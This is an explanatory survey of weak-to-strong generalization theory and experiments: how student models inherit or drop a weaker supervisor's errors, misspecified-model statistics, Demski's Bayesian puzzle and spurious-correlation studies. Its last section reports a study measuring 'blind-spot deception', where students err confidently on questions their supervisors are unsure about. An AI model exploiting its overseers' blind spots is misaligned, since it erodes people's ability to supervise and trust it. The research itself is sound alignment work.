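If the copy is nearly perfect, the gap is the student's error. The formula then describes the same inherited error as the projection picture, but it starts from what the supervisor could not learn.

Xue and colleagues give an example with a target y of variance 1. The supervisor's only input is a noisy version of y, √0.6 × y + √0.4 × z, where z is unrelated noise of variance 1. Its best prediction is 0.6y + 0.49z, so its error is −0.4y + 0.49z, with a mean square of 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40. The student has a feature equal to y but none that tracks z, so it learns 0.6y. It inherits the −0.4y part of the supervisor's error but not the 0.49z part, which leaves a mean squared error of 0.16. The student's predictions are too close to zero, but they rank every input correctly.

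In this example the student also has a huge number of meaningless features, which let it reproduce the supervisor's training labels almost perfectly, including the noise. These features have almost no effect on new inputs, so the memorised noise does no harm. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. The misfit is almost zero on the training examples but 0.24 on new ones, where it equals the gain. Anyone using misfit to study a large student should therefore measure it on inputs the student was not trained on.

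The formula requires the true labels y, but the largest effect that Pₛ(I − P_w) could have on any set of labels can be calculated without them. Xue and colleagues used this worst case to predict which supervisors would produce good students. In each test, they kept the student fixed and varied the supervisor.

| Task | Student | Supervisors | What they trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of molecules | MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Last layer |
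| Moral judgements about short texts | NV-Embed-v2 | 22 text-embedding models | Last layer |
| Science questions, product reviews, everyday reasoning | Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Whole network |

The measure correlated strongly with the student's error in all three settings, including the one where training could change the features. Among supervisors of moderate size in the last setting, it still predicted well how the student would do, even though the number of internal values was a poor guide.

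This doesn't contradict the result that unlabelled data cannot reveal the inherited error. The measure relies on Xue and colleagues' assumption that each supervisor's errors came from fitting true labels with limited features. A supervisor trained on biased labels could learn the bias accurately with its features, and the measure would not detect it. The measure also needs access to the supervisor's internal features, which rules out human supervisors. The theory does not fix the measure's two adjustable settings, the number of features to count and the strength of the shrinkage.

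### The square of the supervisor's error

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) object to the projection picture on the grounds that a student unable to represent its supervisor is different from it but not really stronger. They instead analyse a student that can represent everything its supervisor can. Like Oliveira and Paquette, they use networks with random, fixed features, and the student has far more neurons than its supervisor. Only early stopping helps the student drop its supervisor's errors.

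In the simplest version, inputs vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in many others, and the target uses only the strong ones. Each of the supervisor's neurons responds to a random mixture of all the directions. A supervisor with few neurons cannot isolate the strong directions, so its best fit includes small errors spread over the weak ones. The student learns the strong directions faster than the weak ones. If training stops after it has learned the strong directions but before it has learned much of the weak ones, it has most of the target and little of the supervisor's error.

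Medvedev and colleagues prove that, for suitable networks of this kind, the student's error can be as small as the square of the supervisor's, up to slowly growing factors. For ReLU networks they prove an exponent of 1.49 instead of 2, assuming that certain features behave like Gaussian variables. In simulations, the fitted exponents were 1.85 for ReLU networks and 2.03 for linear ones.

They also prove that no such student can do much better than the square, and the reason is geometric. Scale the target so that its mean square is 1, and let L be the supervisor's error. At the supervisor's best fit, its remaining error is perpendicular to its predictions, so by Pythagoras the predictions have a length of √(1 − L). A student that starts from zero approaches these predictions without overshooting, in the sense that scaling its outputs down never brings them closer to the labels. This confines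 the student to the ball whose diameter runs from the zero function to the supervisor. The target is √(1 + 3L)/2 from the centre of that ball, and the ball's radius is √(1 − L)/2. The student's distance from the target is at least the difference between these, so

student's error ≥ (√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² / 4 ≥ ¾L²

When L is small, the middle expression is close to L². A supervisor with an error of 0.1 cannot produce a student with an error below about 0.009. If the supervisor's error is 0.9, hardly better than always outputting zero, the student's is at least 0.65. (In the example of Xue and colleagues, the student's error of 0.16 is exactly the square of the supervisor's 0.4.)

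Training a chain of students, each on the previous one's labels, doesn't escape the limit. No student's predictions are longer than those of the model it learned from, so every student has an error of at least (1 − √(1 − L))². When the supervisor's error L is 0.9, this minimum is 0.47.

The limit depends on the student starting from zero. A pretrained student that already matched the target would have no error if training stopped immediately, whatever the supervisor's labels. The limit therefore applies to what a student with no relevant knowledge can learn from labels, and it doesn't apply directly to a model such as GPT-4.

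### When the limit is reached

Oliveira and Paquette work out which targets allow the full quadratic improvement. Their inputs are points on a sphere in d dimensions, and they sort functions on the sphere by degree. A function of higher degree varies more rapidly, and the student takes longer to learn it. The time needed for degree k grows roughly as d^(k+1).

Suppose the target has degree 2 and the supervisor has about d³ neurons. The supervisor can represent the target but still has an error of order 1/d, mostly in functions near the limit of its capacity, at about degree 3 and above. If the student stops training once it has learned the degree-2 functions, its error is of order 1/d², the square of the supervisor's. If it stops much earlier, it won't have learned the target, and if it trains much longer, it copies the supervisor's errors. These results assume that formulas derived for Gaussian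 features also hold for ReLU networks, and the formulas closely matched Oliveira and Paquette's simulations.

A target that mixes degrees can prevent the full improvement because the student has to stop training at the same time for all of them. Suppose the supervisor has about d⁵ neurons, and the target is mostly of degree 2 with a very small part of degree 4. The supervisor learns both parts, with an error of order 1/d³. By the time the student has learned the degree-4 part, it has also copied the supervisor's degree-4 errors. The student's lowest possible error is of order 1/d⁵, whereas the square of the supervisor's error is of order 1/d⁶.

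The improvement is much smaller when part of the target is beyond the supervisor's capacity. If the supervisor again has about d³ neurons, and a share c/d of the target's mean square is of degree 4 for some constant c, the supervisor learns the part of degree 2 but misses nearly all of the rest. Its labels then contain almost no information about the missing part. Stopping the student's training early can remove errors of degree 2, but no stopping time recovers what the labels lack. Both models' errors therefore shrink as 1/d, and the student's is smaller by at most a constant factor.

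In the formula for partial filtering, the supervisor's error in the missing directions is eᵢ ≈ −fᵢ, so the student's error there is also about −fᵢ, whatever fraction tᵢ it keeps. Shrinkage can remove components the supervisor wrongly added but can't restore those it left out.

### Too few labels to copy everything

The students so far have had better features than their supervisors, more capacity, or training that stopped at the right time. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* studies a student with none of these advantages. The supervisor and student are both linear models with p weights and no ridge penalty. Each uses the smallest weights that fit its training labels exactly. The supervisor trains on noisy true labels, and the student trains on m labels from the supervisor.

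If m is at least p, the labels determine every weight and the student is an exact copy. With fewer labels, it copies the supervisor only in the m-dimensional subspace spanned by its inputs, as in the ridge example of Xu and colleagues. On average, it keeps a fraction tᵢ of the supervisor's weight in each direction i. The fractions add up to m and are larger in high-variance directions.

Whether this helps depends on how quickly the variances fall. The paper assumes that direction i has variance 1/iᵃ and that the target's weights are equally large on average in every direction. If a is between 1 and 2, in the limit of large p the student beats its supervisor whenever m is a fixed share of p below 100%. If a is between 2 and about 2.41, the student does so only if m exceeds a certain share of p. A very small m can be harmful because the student loses too much of the target. If the supervisor's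 labels contain little noise and a is between 2 and 2.5, no fixed number of labels produces an improvement as p grows.

These results seem to disagree with those of Dong and colleagues, for whom more labels always reduce the student's variance, but the students in that work lack some of the supervisor's features. They cannot copy the errors in those features however many labels they get, so more labels only average out noise. When both models have the same features, only the shortage of labels prevents the student from copying the supervisor's errors, so adding labels lets the student copy them.

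The paper's second model combines the two cases. The student has more random features than its supervisor, and both features and labels can be scarce. If labels are scarcer, the student improves on its supervisor only when m falls in a certain range. If features are scarcer, the student needs more than a certain number of them to improve, and extra labels then help. If there are more than p of both, the student copies its supervisor exactly. Making the student larger can therefore help it or make it copy its supervisor more, depending on whether labels or features are scarcer.

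Too many labels may also harm language models. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* cites experiments by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which students of a smaller model gradually lost their advantage over it as they trained on more of its labels.

### Training that changes the features

All the theorems above assume that the student's features stay fixed. Dong et al. and Xue et al. defend this by arguing that fine-tuning changes a large pretrained model so little that a linear model is a good approximation. If the features change, the labels affect which directions the student can use, and we can no longer calculate the fractions tᵢ before training.

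*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a student that learns its features from a supervisor's labels. The images are artificial, with two patches that contain signals and one that contains noise. Some signals are easy, like a dog's face, and others are hard, like its tail. The supervisor is linear. Each hard signal appears equally often in a positive and a negative form, which cancel out in a linear model, so the supervisor's labels are no better than chance on images with only hard signals. The student is a small ReLU network that could in principle classify every image correctly.

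With plenty of data, the student's error on new images falls almost to zero early in training, while it still disagrees with many of the supervisor's labels. This happens because many images contain both an easy and a hard signal. The supervisor labels these images correctly using the easy signal, and the student learns that the hard signal goes with the same label. In experiments, training until the student fitted every label raised its error back to about the supervisor's level. With less data, the student memorises the wrong labels using the noise patches. This is harmless if there are enough examples, but otherwise it makes the student worse on new images.

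Unlike Oliveira and Paquette's students, this student learns signals that its supervisor can't represent. Much of the difference comes from the data. Easy and hard signals occur together, so the supervisor's labels are correlated with the hard signals. For this reason, Oh and colleagues require images with both signals to be much more common than images with only hard ones. In Oliveira and Paquette's example, the missing part of the target is perpendicular to the part the supervisor has learned, so there is no such correlation.

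Pretraining can give a student information that its supervisor's labels lack. Moniri and Hassani study a nonlinear student that learns an easy feature from its supervisor and already has a harder one from pretraining. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume less prior knowledge and follow training over many steps. Their student is a reward model that scores a reply by adding up its scores for several tasks. Each task's score depends on one direction in the d-dimensional input space. Pretraining identifies a smaller, s-dimensional space that contains the right direction, but not the direction itself. The supervisor is a small network that has specialised in one task.

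The student finds the direction for that task after about s^(3/2) examples, regardless of d. It also keeps the features it uses for other tasks if enough of its neurons serve them. Ordinary fine-tuning on the true scores for the same task can destroy features whose directions resemble the new one. However, ordinary fine-tuning here uses inputs from all d dimensions, while the weak supervisor's student trains almost entirely on inputs from the relevant space. Because the comparison changes both the labels and the inputs, it doesn't show that the weak labels protect the other features.

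Awano and Suzuki prove only that, on the supervisor's own task, the student's direction is within roughly the supervisor's own error of the right one. If the supervisor has learned a slightly wrong direction, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the student will correct it.

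## Misspecified models in statistics and in supervision

Statisticians call a model *misspecified* if no setting of its parameters could have produced the data. A student whose model class does not contain its supervisor is misspecified in this sense, so theory dating from the 1960s already describes where its training ends up. That theory is mostly for people who trust their data and doubt their model, but when the supervisor is flawed, the error may be in the data rather than the model.

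### The pseudo-true parameter

Suppose a supervisor answers the same yes-or-no question many times and says "yes" 60% of the time, but the student can only give "yes" a probability of 0.2 or 0.8. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a statistical model, chooses the value that makes the observed answers more probable. This is equivalent to minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln(student's probability for the answer given). With many answers, the chosen value is the one with the smaller KL divergence, KL(supervisor‖student), which is 0.105 at 0.8 and 0.382 at 0.2. The student therefore ends at 0.8, although the supervisor's rate is 0.6.

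The value 0.8 is the *pseudo-true parameter*. *On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations* (Avella Medina, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2021) defines this as the parameter that best approximates, in KL divergence, the process that produced the data. The paper cites Huber (1967) and White (1982) for conditions under which maximum-likelihood estimates converge to it. The projection that cross-entropy training produces is therefore the pseudo-true parameter. The same holds for squared loss, because minimizing it is maximum likelihood for a model where each label equals the student's prediction plus Gaussian noise of fixed variance.

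A Bayesian learner multiplies the prior probability of each parameter value by the probability that value gives to the data, then rescales the results to get the posterior. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior eventually concentrates on the set of parameter values closest to the data-generating process. This set contains only the true value if the model is correct, but it can contain several values if the model is wrong, and the posterior may then keep shifting among them.

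This can happen with the two-valued student. Suppose the supervisor says "yes" with probability 0.5, halfway between the student's only two possible values, 0.2 and 0.8. Each "yes" multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each "no" divides them by four. After 100 answers, there is a 37% chance that one kind of answer leads by ten or more, which gives odds of at least a million to one for one of the values. The learner is then almost certain of one of two equally bad values, and with more answers it will at some point become almost certain of the other.

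### Narrow intervals around the wrong value

With a limited number of labels, the student's estimate varies from one sample to another. Suppose there are n independent labels. Let V be the curvature of the expected loss at the pseudo-true parameter, and let D be the mean square of the slope of the loss on a single label there. The variance of the estimate is then approximately

V⁻¹DV⁻¹ / n

Statisticians call this the sandwich variance, because D sits between two copies of V⁻¹. When the model is correct, V and D are equal, and the formula reduces to V⁻¹/n. A Bayesian posterior has variance V⁻¹/n whether or not the model is correct, so its stated uncertainty can be wrong even with unlimited data (Fan, Ohn and colleagues, 2025, *Variational bagging*).

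For example, suppose a student learns a single constant μ under an assumed label variance of 1, when the actual variance is 4. The loss on a label y is (y − μ)²/2, so V is 1 and D is 4. The estimate has variance 4/n, but the posterior has variance 1/n. The student's 95% intervals are therefore half as wide as they should be and contain the pseudo-true value only 67% of the time.

One repair is to draw many new datasets from the original one, with replacement, compute a posterior for each and average them. If each new dataset is c times as large as the original, the averaged posterior has a variance of (V⁻¹ + V⁻¹DV⁻¹)/(cn). In the example this is 5/(cn), which is slightly too large for c = 1 and exactly right for c = 1.25. Fan and colleagues reduce the computation by approximating each posterior.

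Another approach is to raise the probability of the data to a power α below 1 before multiplying it by the prior. Avella Medina and colleagues prove that, in large samples, this widens the posterior as though there were only αn labels, without moving its centre. Here α = 1/4 gives the right width. They also derive the α that brings the posterior closest, on average, to the one a correct model would have given. If the pseudo-true value is 1 away from the correct value, a student with 10,000 labels and only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being misspecified should use an α of about one half.

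All these corrections concern uncertainty about the pseudo-true value. Suppose the supervisor in the example also overrates everything by 1 point. With 10,000 labels, the correct standard error is 0.02, so the target is 50 standard errors from the student's estimate. A perfectly calibrated interval for the pseudo-true value would almost certainly exclude the target.

### Omitted variables

Economists know the inherited error of a linear student as *omitted-variable bias*. In an example from Avella Medina and colleagues, an outcome depends on two sets of variables, W and Z:

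Y = θ₀W + γ₀Z + noise

The statistician can only observe W and fits Y = θW. When W and Z are single variables, the pseudo-true weight is

θ\* = θ₀ + γ₀ E[WZ] / E[W²]

The last term is the bias. It arises because W partly stands in for the missing Z.

To apply this to supervision, let θ₀W be the target and γ₀Z the supervisor's error. Suppose the right score for a chatbot's reply is 2W, where W is its accuracy, but the supervisor also adds 0.5Z, where Z is its length. Let both variables have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.6. A student that can measure accuracy but not length learns a weight of 2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.3. It inherits an error of 0.3W, which has a mean square of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the supervisor's error. The remaining 0.16 comes from the part of the length bias that accuracy cannot predict, which the student does not inherit. If length and accuracy were uncorrelated,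 the student would inherit none of the length bias.

An economist who wants to know θ₀ would try to measure Z and add it to the model. Doing the same here gives the student 2W + 0.5Z. The weight on accuracy is now correct, but the student has copied the whole length bias, and its error has risen from 0.09 to 0.25. To reach the target, 2W, the length term must also be deleted after training. This works only if length does not affect the correct score. If the correct score includes an extra 0.2Z, the student learns a weight of 0.7 on length, and deleting the term removes the correct 0.2 along with the wrong 0.5.

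### Three mismatches

A fit that would be judged poor in statistics can be exactly right in supervision. For example, if a student fits straight lines to the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with labels 0, −2 and 2, its best fit is y = x, with a mean squared error of 2 against the labels. A statistician who trusts these labels would conclude that the line misses a bend and would probably try a parabola. But if the target is y = x and the bend is the supervisor's mistake, the line is exactly right and a parabola would copy the mistake.

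Calling a student misspecified can mean that the student class cannot fit the labels, that it cannot fit the target, or that the loss assumes the wrong kind of noise. Interpreted as a noise model, squared loss assumes that the supervisor's errors are independent, with mean zero and the same variance at every input.

| Target | Labels | Student learns | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
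| (−1, 0, 1) | (0, −2, 2) | x | 2 | 0 |
| (0, −2, 2) | (0, −2, 2) | x | 0 | 2 |
| (−1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 2) | 1 + x | 1 | 1 |

In the top row, the class contains the target but not the labels. This mismatch helps, and it is the only source of improvement when the student is trained to the best fit in a linear class.

In the middle row, the class does not contain the target, which harms the student even with perfect labels. The misfit is the same as in the top row.

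In the bottom row, the class contains both the target and the labels. Only the noise assumption is wrong, because the supervisor overrates every input by 1. The student inherits the whole shift. The usual tests for misspecification, some of which compare V with D, would not detect the shift, because the average label fits a line exactly.

The noise assumption is also wrong in the top row, where the supervisor's errors are (1, −2, 1), so they do not average to zero at each input. This does no harm because the errors are uncorrelated with everything the student can use.

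A correct noise assumption can sometimes remove an inherited error. Suppose one yes-or-no label in five is flipped at random, which turns a correct probability of 0.9 into 0.74. A developer who knows the flip rate can convert the student's probability p to 0.6p + 0.2 before comparing it with the labels, so the student matches the flipped labels when p = 0.9. This requires knowing how the supervisor errs, and a developer who assumed a flip rate of 10% would get p = 0.8 instead.

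### Which inputs the supervisor labels

If a model is correct, the choice of inputs affects only how quickly it learns. A student that fits lines to correct labels from y = x finds that line from any two or more different inputs. If the model is misspecified, the input frequencies also change what it learns, as noted for squared loss.

The target is again y = x, and the supervisor's errors are 1, −2 and 1 at the inputs −1, 0 and 1. When the inputs are equally common, the errors cancel and the student inherits none of them. If half of the labelled examples have input 0 and a quarter have each of the other inputs, the average error is ¼ × 1 + ½ × (−2) + ¼ × 1 = −0.5, so the student learns x − 0.5.

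| Share of labels at −1, 0 and 1 | Student learns | Inherited error |
|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | x | 0 |
| ¼, ½, ¼ | x − 0.5 | −0.5 |
| ½, ¼, ¼ | 0.18 + 0.73x | 0.18 − 0.27x |

The last row shows that uneven weights on the outer inputs also change the slope. The zero-correlation condition for classifiers is an average over inputs too, so a supervisor whose errors cancel on one mix of questions may bias the student on another.

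Developers often change this mix, for instance by collecting extra labels on questions that seem difficult. If the middle input is the difficult one, where the supervisor's error is largest, extra labels there create a bias.

A developer can also use reweighting to test whether any member of the student class fits the labels everywhere. If students trained on the same labels with different weights differ by more than chance would explain, no member does. But the test cannot detect an inherited error that lies wholly inside the class. For example, if a supervisor overrates everything by 1, the student learns 1 + x under all three sets of weights.

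### Bayesian learners and convexity

Berk's result leaves open how quickly a Bayesian learner approaches the pseudo-true parameter and what happens in very large models. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) gives two main conditions under which the posterior concentrates near the distribution closest to the data. The prior must put enough probability near that distribution, and the model must not be too complex for the amount of data. The rate of concentration depends on both conditions. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the condition on the prior is not enough by itself.

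Convexity simplifies the theory. Here a model is convex if mixing any two of its distributions gives another of its distributions. Let p\* be the member closest to the data-generating process, and p any other member. Kleijn and van der Vaart prove that, in a convex model,

E[p(Y) / p\*(Y)] ≤ 1

where E averages over the actual data. The proof is another small step. Moving from p\* a fraction λ of the way towards p changes the KL divergence from the data at an initial rate of 1 − E[p/p\*]. Since p\* is already the closest member, this rate cannot be negative.

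With independent labels, these ratios multiply, so the average of their product also stays at or below 1. After any number of labels, the chance that p is ahead of p\* by a factor of 1,000 is therefore at most 1 in 1,000, the same guarantee that a correct model gives.

A model with only two separate values is not convex. Suppose the student is limited to 0.2 and 0.8, and the supervisor says "yes" 60% of the time. The average likelihood ratio of the worse value (0.2) to the better one (0.8) is then 0.6 × ¼ + 0.4 × 4 = 1.75. After 50 answers, there is about a 10% chance that the worse value fits them at least as well as the better one. If the supervisor said "yes" 80% of the time, that chance would be less than 1 in 10,000.

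Rapid convergence is good if the data are right. If the supervisor is flawed, the distribution closest to the labels may contain inherited error. The labels then count against the target as they do against any other alternative p, and training will reliably reject the target even when the model is convex and contains it.

### When a Bayesian learner overfits easy questions

Kleijn and van der Vaart show that some wrong noise assumptions are harmless. A learner that assumes Gaussian noise can still find the right regression function when the noise is not Gaussian, much as least squares does. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a case where a wrong noise assumption does great harm even though the model contains the correct function and the labels are right on average.

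In the simplest experiment, the correct function is zero everywhere. Each example depends on a fair coin flip. On heads, the input is a random number between −1 and 1 and the label is Gaussian noise. On tails, both input and label are exactly 0. The learner averages over polynomials of degree up to 50 and assumes that the noise is equally large everywhere. With 100 examples, the learner's average prediction was a wildly bending curve, even though the noiseless points lie exactly on the correct curve. A learner trained only on the noisy points did well.

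Grünwald and van Ommen got similar results when the label depended on four of 50 possible variables. Over the first 100 examples, the learner's average squared error was about three times that of the best model. It eventually recovered, but needed far more data to do so with 100 possible variables than with 50. They suspect that it would never recover with infinitely many. Grünwald and Langford had already proved that this can happen in a more artificial classification problem.

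The failure comes from a lack of convexity. Straight lines form a convex class of functions, but distributions that consist of a line plus Gaussian noise do not form a convex model, because a mixture of two bell curves with different centres is not a bell curve. A mixture of models can therefore make predictions that no single model can. Each polynomial has to use one noise level for all inputs, but the predictions of a mixture of complicated polynomials can have very little spread at zero and much more elsewhere. The mixture then assigns very high probability to the labels in the noiseless half of the data, but its curve is badly wrong at other inputs.

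In the published version, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) call this *hypercompression*, because the mixture predicts the labels better than the best single model does. It is also a warning sign that the model or prior is wrong. In one run with about 90 examples, an advantage as large as the mixture's would have had a probability below e⁻³⁰ if both had been right.

Their remedy is a lower *learning rate* η. The learner raises the probability of the data to the power η, as with α above, so each label counts for less. Their SafeBayes method chooses η by going through the data in order for each of several candidate values. At each step, it draws a single model at random from the current posterior and scores that model's prediction of the next label. It then picks the η with the lowest expected total loss. An ordinary Bayesian would score the whole mixture, which rewards the behaviour that causes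 the problem. In the polynomial experiment, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 and the overfitting largely disappeared, whereas choosing η by standard Bayesian methods failed.

Grünwald and van Ommen describe their data as "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave this way. When they added a little noise to the easy points, the effects were smaller. A supervisor who is perfectly reliable on trivial questions and erratic on hard ones would have roughly the same error pattern as the original data. They add in a supplement that SafeBayes cannot handle every problem caused by misspecification.

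For linear models with a Gaussian prior, lowering η has the same effect on the average prediction as a ridge penalty of 1/η. In the experiments, this removes noise that would eventually have averaged out. A fixed η does not change the pseudo-true parameter, so if the supervisor overrates everything by 1, a student with an η of 0.4 will still learn the shift, but will need two and a half times as many labels.

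### Demski's puzzle

In 2025 the alignment researcher Abram Demski asked why a strong Bayesian student should ever do better than its supervisor. A stronger model should have every hypothesis that a weaker one has, and more, so with enough labels it should find the hypothesis that describes the supervisor and imitate the supervisor. Bayesian methods usually work best when some hypothesis fits the data well, but here the student benefits when none does.

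Demski's first answer is that a student can have all of the supervisor's hypotheses and still have none that matches the supervisor. A weak model may be undecided between several hypotheses and act on a different one each time it produces a label. Suppose it behaves well in 90% of its outputs and badly in 10%. A student could have a hypothesis for good behaviour and one for bad, but none for a 90:10 mixture. It would then choose good behaviour as the better fit. In the terms used above, the student's hypotheses do not form a convex model.

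The good hypothesis must assign some probability to mistakes, or a single bad output would rule it out. Suppose the supervisor behaves well 90% of the time, and the student has only two hypotheses: a good one that assigns 99% probability to good behaviour and a bad one that assigns 1%. The student will settle on the good one and make a tenth of its supervisor's mistakes. But a student that can also represent 90% will learn 90%. Demski compares exact imitation to emulating an old games console, which takes a much more powerful machine than the original. A student may need to be far stronger than its supervisor to imitate it exactly, but at some point it will be.

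Demski also considers a student that learns from a textbook full of typos. Even if the student can't predict the typos, it could treat them as random noise and make new ones at the same rate. Demski finds this argument so convincing that he is puzzled by the improvement seen in practice. Part of the explanation is how the student produces its outputs. A student that has learned "the right letter 98% of the time" will reproduce the error rate if it samples from its probabilities, but will make no typos if it always gives the most likely letter. Choosing the most likely letter removes only random errors. If the book misspells a word the same way every time, the student will repeat the misspelling because it is the most likely version.

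Demski proposes changing how the student learns. An ordinary Bayesian update treats each label as a fact, whereas *virtual evidence* changes the odds by a limited amount. Doubling the odds, for example, would raise a probability of 2/3 to 4/5. Labels that deserve more trust can have a larger effect. Demski notes that this alone only delays imitation, for the same reason that a fixed learning rate does. He therefore also limits the total influence of the supervisor's labels, so each label must count for less as the number of labels grows.

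Suppose a student starts with odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the target over imitating the supervisor, and even odds between the target and a useless guess. Each full-strength label typically multiplies the odds of imitation over the target by 1.1 and doubles the odds of the target over the useless guess. If total influence is limited to the equivalent of 20 full-strength labels, the student still favours the target over imitation by 1.5 to 1, and over the useless guess by a million to one. With a limit of 100 labels, it favours imitation over the target by more than 1,000 to 1. With a limit of one label, it favours the target over the useless guess by only 2 to 1.

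A suitable limit exists in this example because the student learns the target's main pattern from the labels much faster than it learns the supervisor's errors. If the errors are as easy to learn as the target, no limit separates them. Finding the right limit also requires knowing how fast the student learns the errors, which the supervisor's labels do not show.

In the linear model of Avella Medina and colleagues, a student with a Gaussian prior that learns one constant ends up at a weighted average of its starting value and the mean label. The weights are κ, the strength of the prior, and αn, where n is the number of labels. If α is fixed, αn grows without limit as n increases, and the student copies the supervisor. If α shrinks so that αn approaches a limit B, the student keeps only a fraction B/(B + κ) of the supervisor's shift, however many labels it is trained on. It also keeps a fraction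 κ/(B + κ) of any error in its starting value. Limiting the labels' influence in this way thus works like stopping a pretrained student's training early.

Demski acknowledges gaps in his proposal, which he wrote in a hurry. He does not define the "amount" of evidence that the limit applies to. Some of the statistical patterns in the supervisor's labels may be wrong, and the student would still learn from them. He suspects his explanation of the improvement gives too little weight to gradient descent. He does not expect virtual evidence to make superhuman performance more likely or to help on unfamiliar kinds of input. On the usual explanation of weak-to-strong generalization, the student already knows the desired behaviour from pretraining and the labels only bring it out, so human-level performance may be the ceiling. If the pretraining data also contain many outputs from the weak supervisor,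 the student may have learned to imitate it before seeing any labels.

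## Experiments on systematic and shared errors

The geometry predicts that a student will copy the errors it can express in its own features and drop the rest, whatever the supervisor's overall accuracy. A direct test would hold that accuracy fixed and change only whether the student can express the errors. Burns and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on their science questions, comparing random label flips with the errors of a supervisor that used the student's own features. Most other studies change several things at once or train no student, so their results may fit the prediction but don't test it directly.

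### Random, systematic and shared errors

Suppose two raters each mislabel one answer in five. If their mistakes are slips that could happen on any answer, the errors are *random*, and both will be wrong on only about 4% of answers. If one rater always marks down answers with spelling mistakes, the errors are *systematic*, because anyone who knows the habit can predict them from the answer. If both raters have this habit, the errors are also *shared*, and both may be wrong on as many as 20%.

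Collecting more labels averages out random errors but not systematic ones. Adding a second rater helps with a systematic error only if the raters don't share it. A student can also share errors with its supervisor before any training. If both misread double negatives, the supervisor's labels will confirm the student's mistake.

### Supervisors that rely on the background

An image classifier that has seen cows mostly in pastures and camels mostly in deserts may learn to recognise the background instead of the animal. This is a spurious correlation, and it produces systematic errors on the minority of pictures with unusual backgrounds. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied how a student's gain depends on ℓ, the minority share of the supervisor's training data, and u, the minority share of the pictures that the supervisor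 labels for the student.

Their theory extends the feature-overlap model of Dong and colleagues. In the simplest case, the two models represent backgrounds in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of labels. Up to a common factor, their errors are then

supervisor's error = p + (t − ℓ)²m

student's error = 1 + (u − ℓ)²m

Here t is the minority share in the test data, p is one more than the number of background features the supervisor uses, and m measures how far apart the two groups of pictures are in those features. When p = 3, m = 50, ℓ = 0.4 and t = 0.5, the supervisor's error is 3.5.

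| Minority share in the student's data (u) | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | −2.0 |

The student does best when its data have the same mix of backgrounds as the supervisor's, even though the test data have a different one. The student can't represent backgrounds as its supervisor does, so it averages the supervisor's answers over the backgrounds in its own data. Those answers are most reliable near the average background the supervisor learned from. If the student's mix differs enough from the supervisor's, the student does worse than its supervisor even with unlimited labels.

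Liu and colleagues tested this on four image datasets: birds on land or water, faces in which age correlates with gender, objects on typical backgrounds, and cats and dogs indoors or outdoors. They paired five pretrained vision models as supervisors and students and trained only the last layers. Adding minority pictures to the student's data increased its gain over the supervisor when the supervisor had learned from balanced data. When the supervisor had learned from the original, skewed data, with at most 5% minority pictures, the gain was positive if the student's data were equally skewed but shrank as they became more balanced. The supervisor's accuracy doesn't depend on the student's data, so the shrinking gain means that balancing the data made these students less accurate.

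This tests one part of the geometry, the claim that the frequencies of the inputs help determine what the student inherits. It is weaker evidence about which errors a student copies. Like the model it extends, the theory covers only noise from a limited number of true labels, so it leaves out supervisors that would rely on backgrounds no matter how many labels they saw. Liu and colleagues varied the similarity of the two models' features only in simulations, where greater similarity reduced the gain, as predicted.

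Their remedy is to train the student as usual, keep only the examples on which it is most confident, and train it again with a loss that penalizes disagreement less. If the student gives the supervisor's label a probability of P, this loss is (1 − P^q)/q, where q is between 0 and 1. For P = 0.01, cross-entropy gives a loss of 4.6, while the new loss with q = 0.5 gives 1.8, so a few wrong labels have less influence.

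Retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, models and data mix. The average relative improvement ranged from 4% to 12% across datasets. On the bird pictures, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose by 21% in relative terms.

The method needs no information about which pictures belong to the minority. However, when the supervisor's data were skewed and the student's were balanced, most of the benefit came from selecting confident examples, which removed a disproportionate number of minority pictures. The method therefore works partly by making the student's data resemble the supervisor's skewed data.

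### Confident errors where the supervisor is unsure

Selecting examples by confidence assumes that confident students are usually right. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) looked for students that were confidently wrong on questions where their supervisors were unsure. They used two datasets in which people had chosen the better of two chatbot replies, mostly with harmlessness in mind. All models were from the Llama family. Supervisors learned from the human choices, and students learned from their supervisor's choices. Each was trained either to imitate the preferred replies or by reinforcement learning, which gave four training pipelines on each dataset.

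A model's confidence in the better reply is a score between 0 and 1, based on how much more probability the model assigns to that reply than to the other. Osooli and colleagues define *blind-spot deception* as the share of a student's errors on which the student's score is below 0.25 and the supervisor's is between 0.25 and 0.75. They also tried other thresholds. Despite its name, the measure does not test whether the student intends to deceive.

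The share of blind-spot errors was between 0.2% and 16% in seven of the eight settings, and 46% in the eighth, where both models had learned by reinforcement learning. The variance of the student's scores predicted this share best, with a rank correlation of 0.93, or 0.89 without that eighth setting. The covariance between student and supervisor had a correlation of only 0.60, which could easily be chance with eight settings. On one dataset, though, the pipeline with the most blind-spot errors (16%) had a lower variance than another with 7%.

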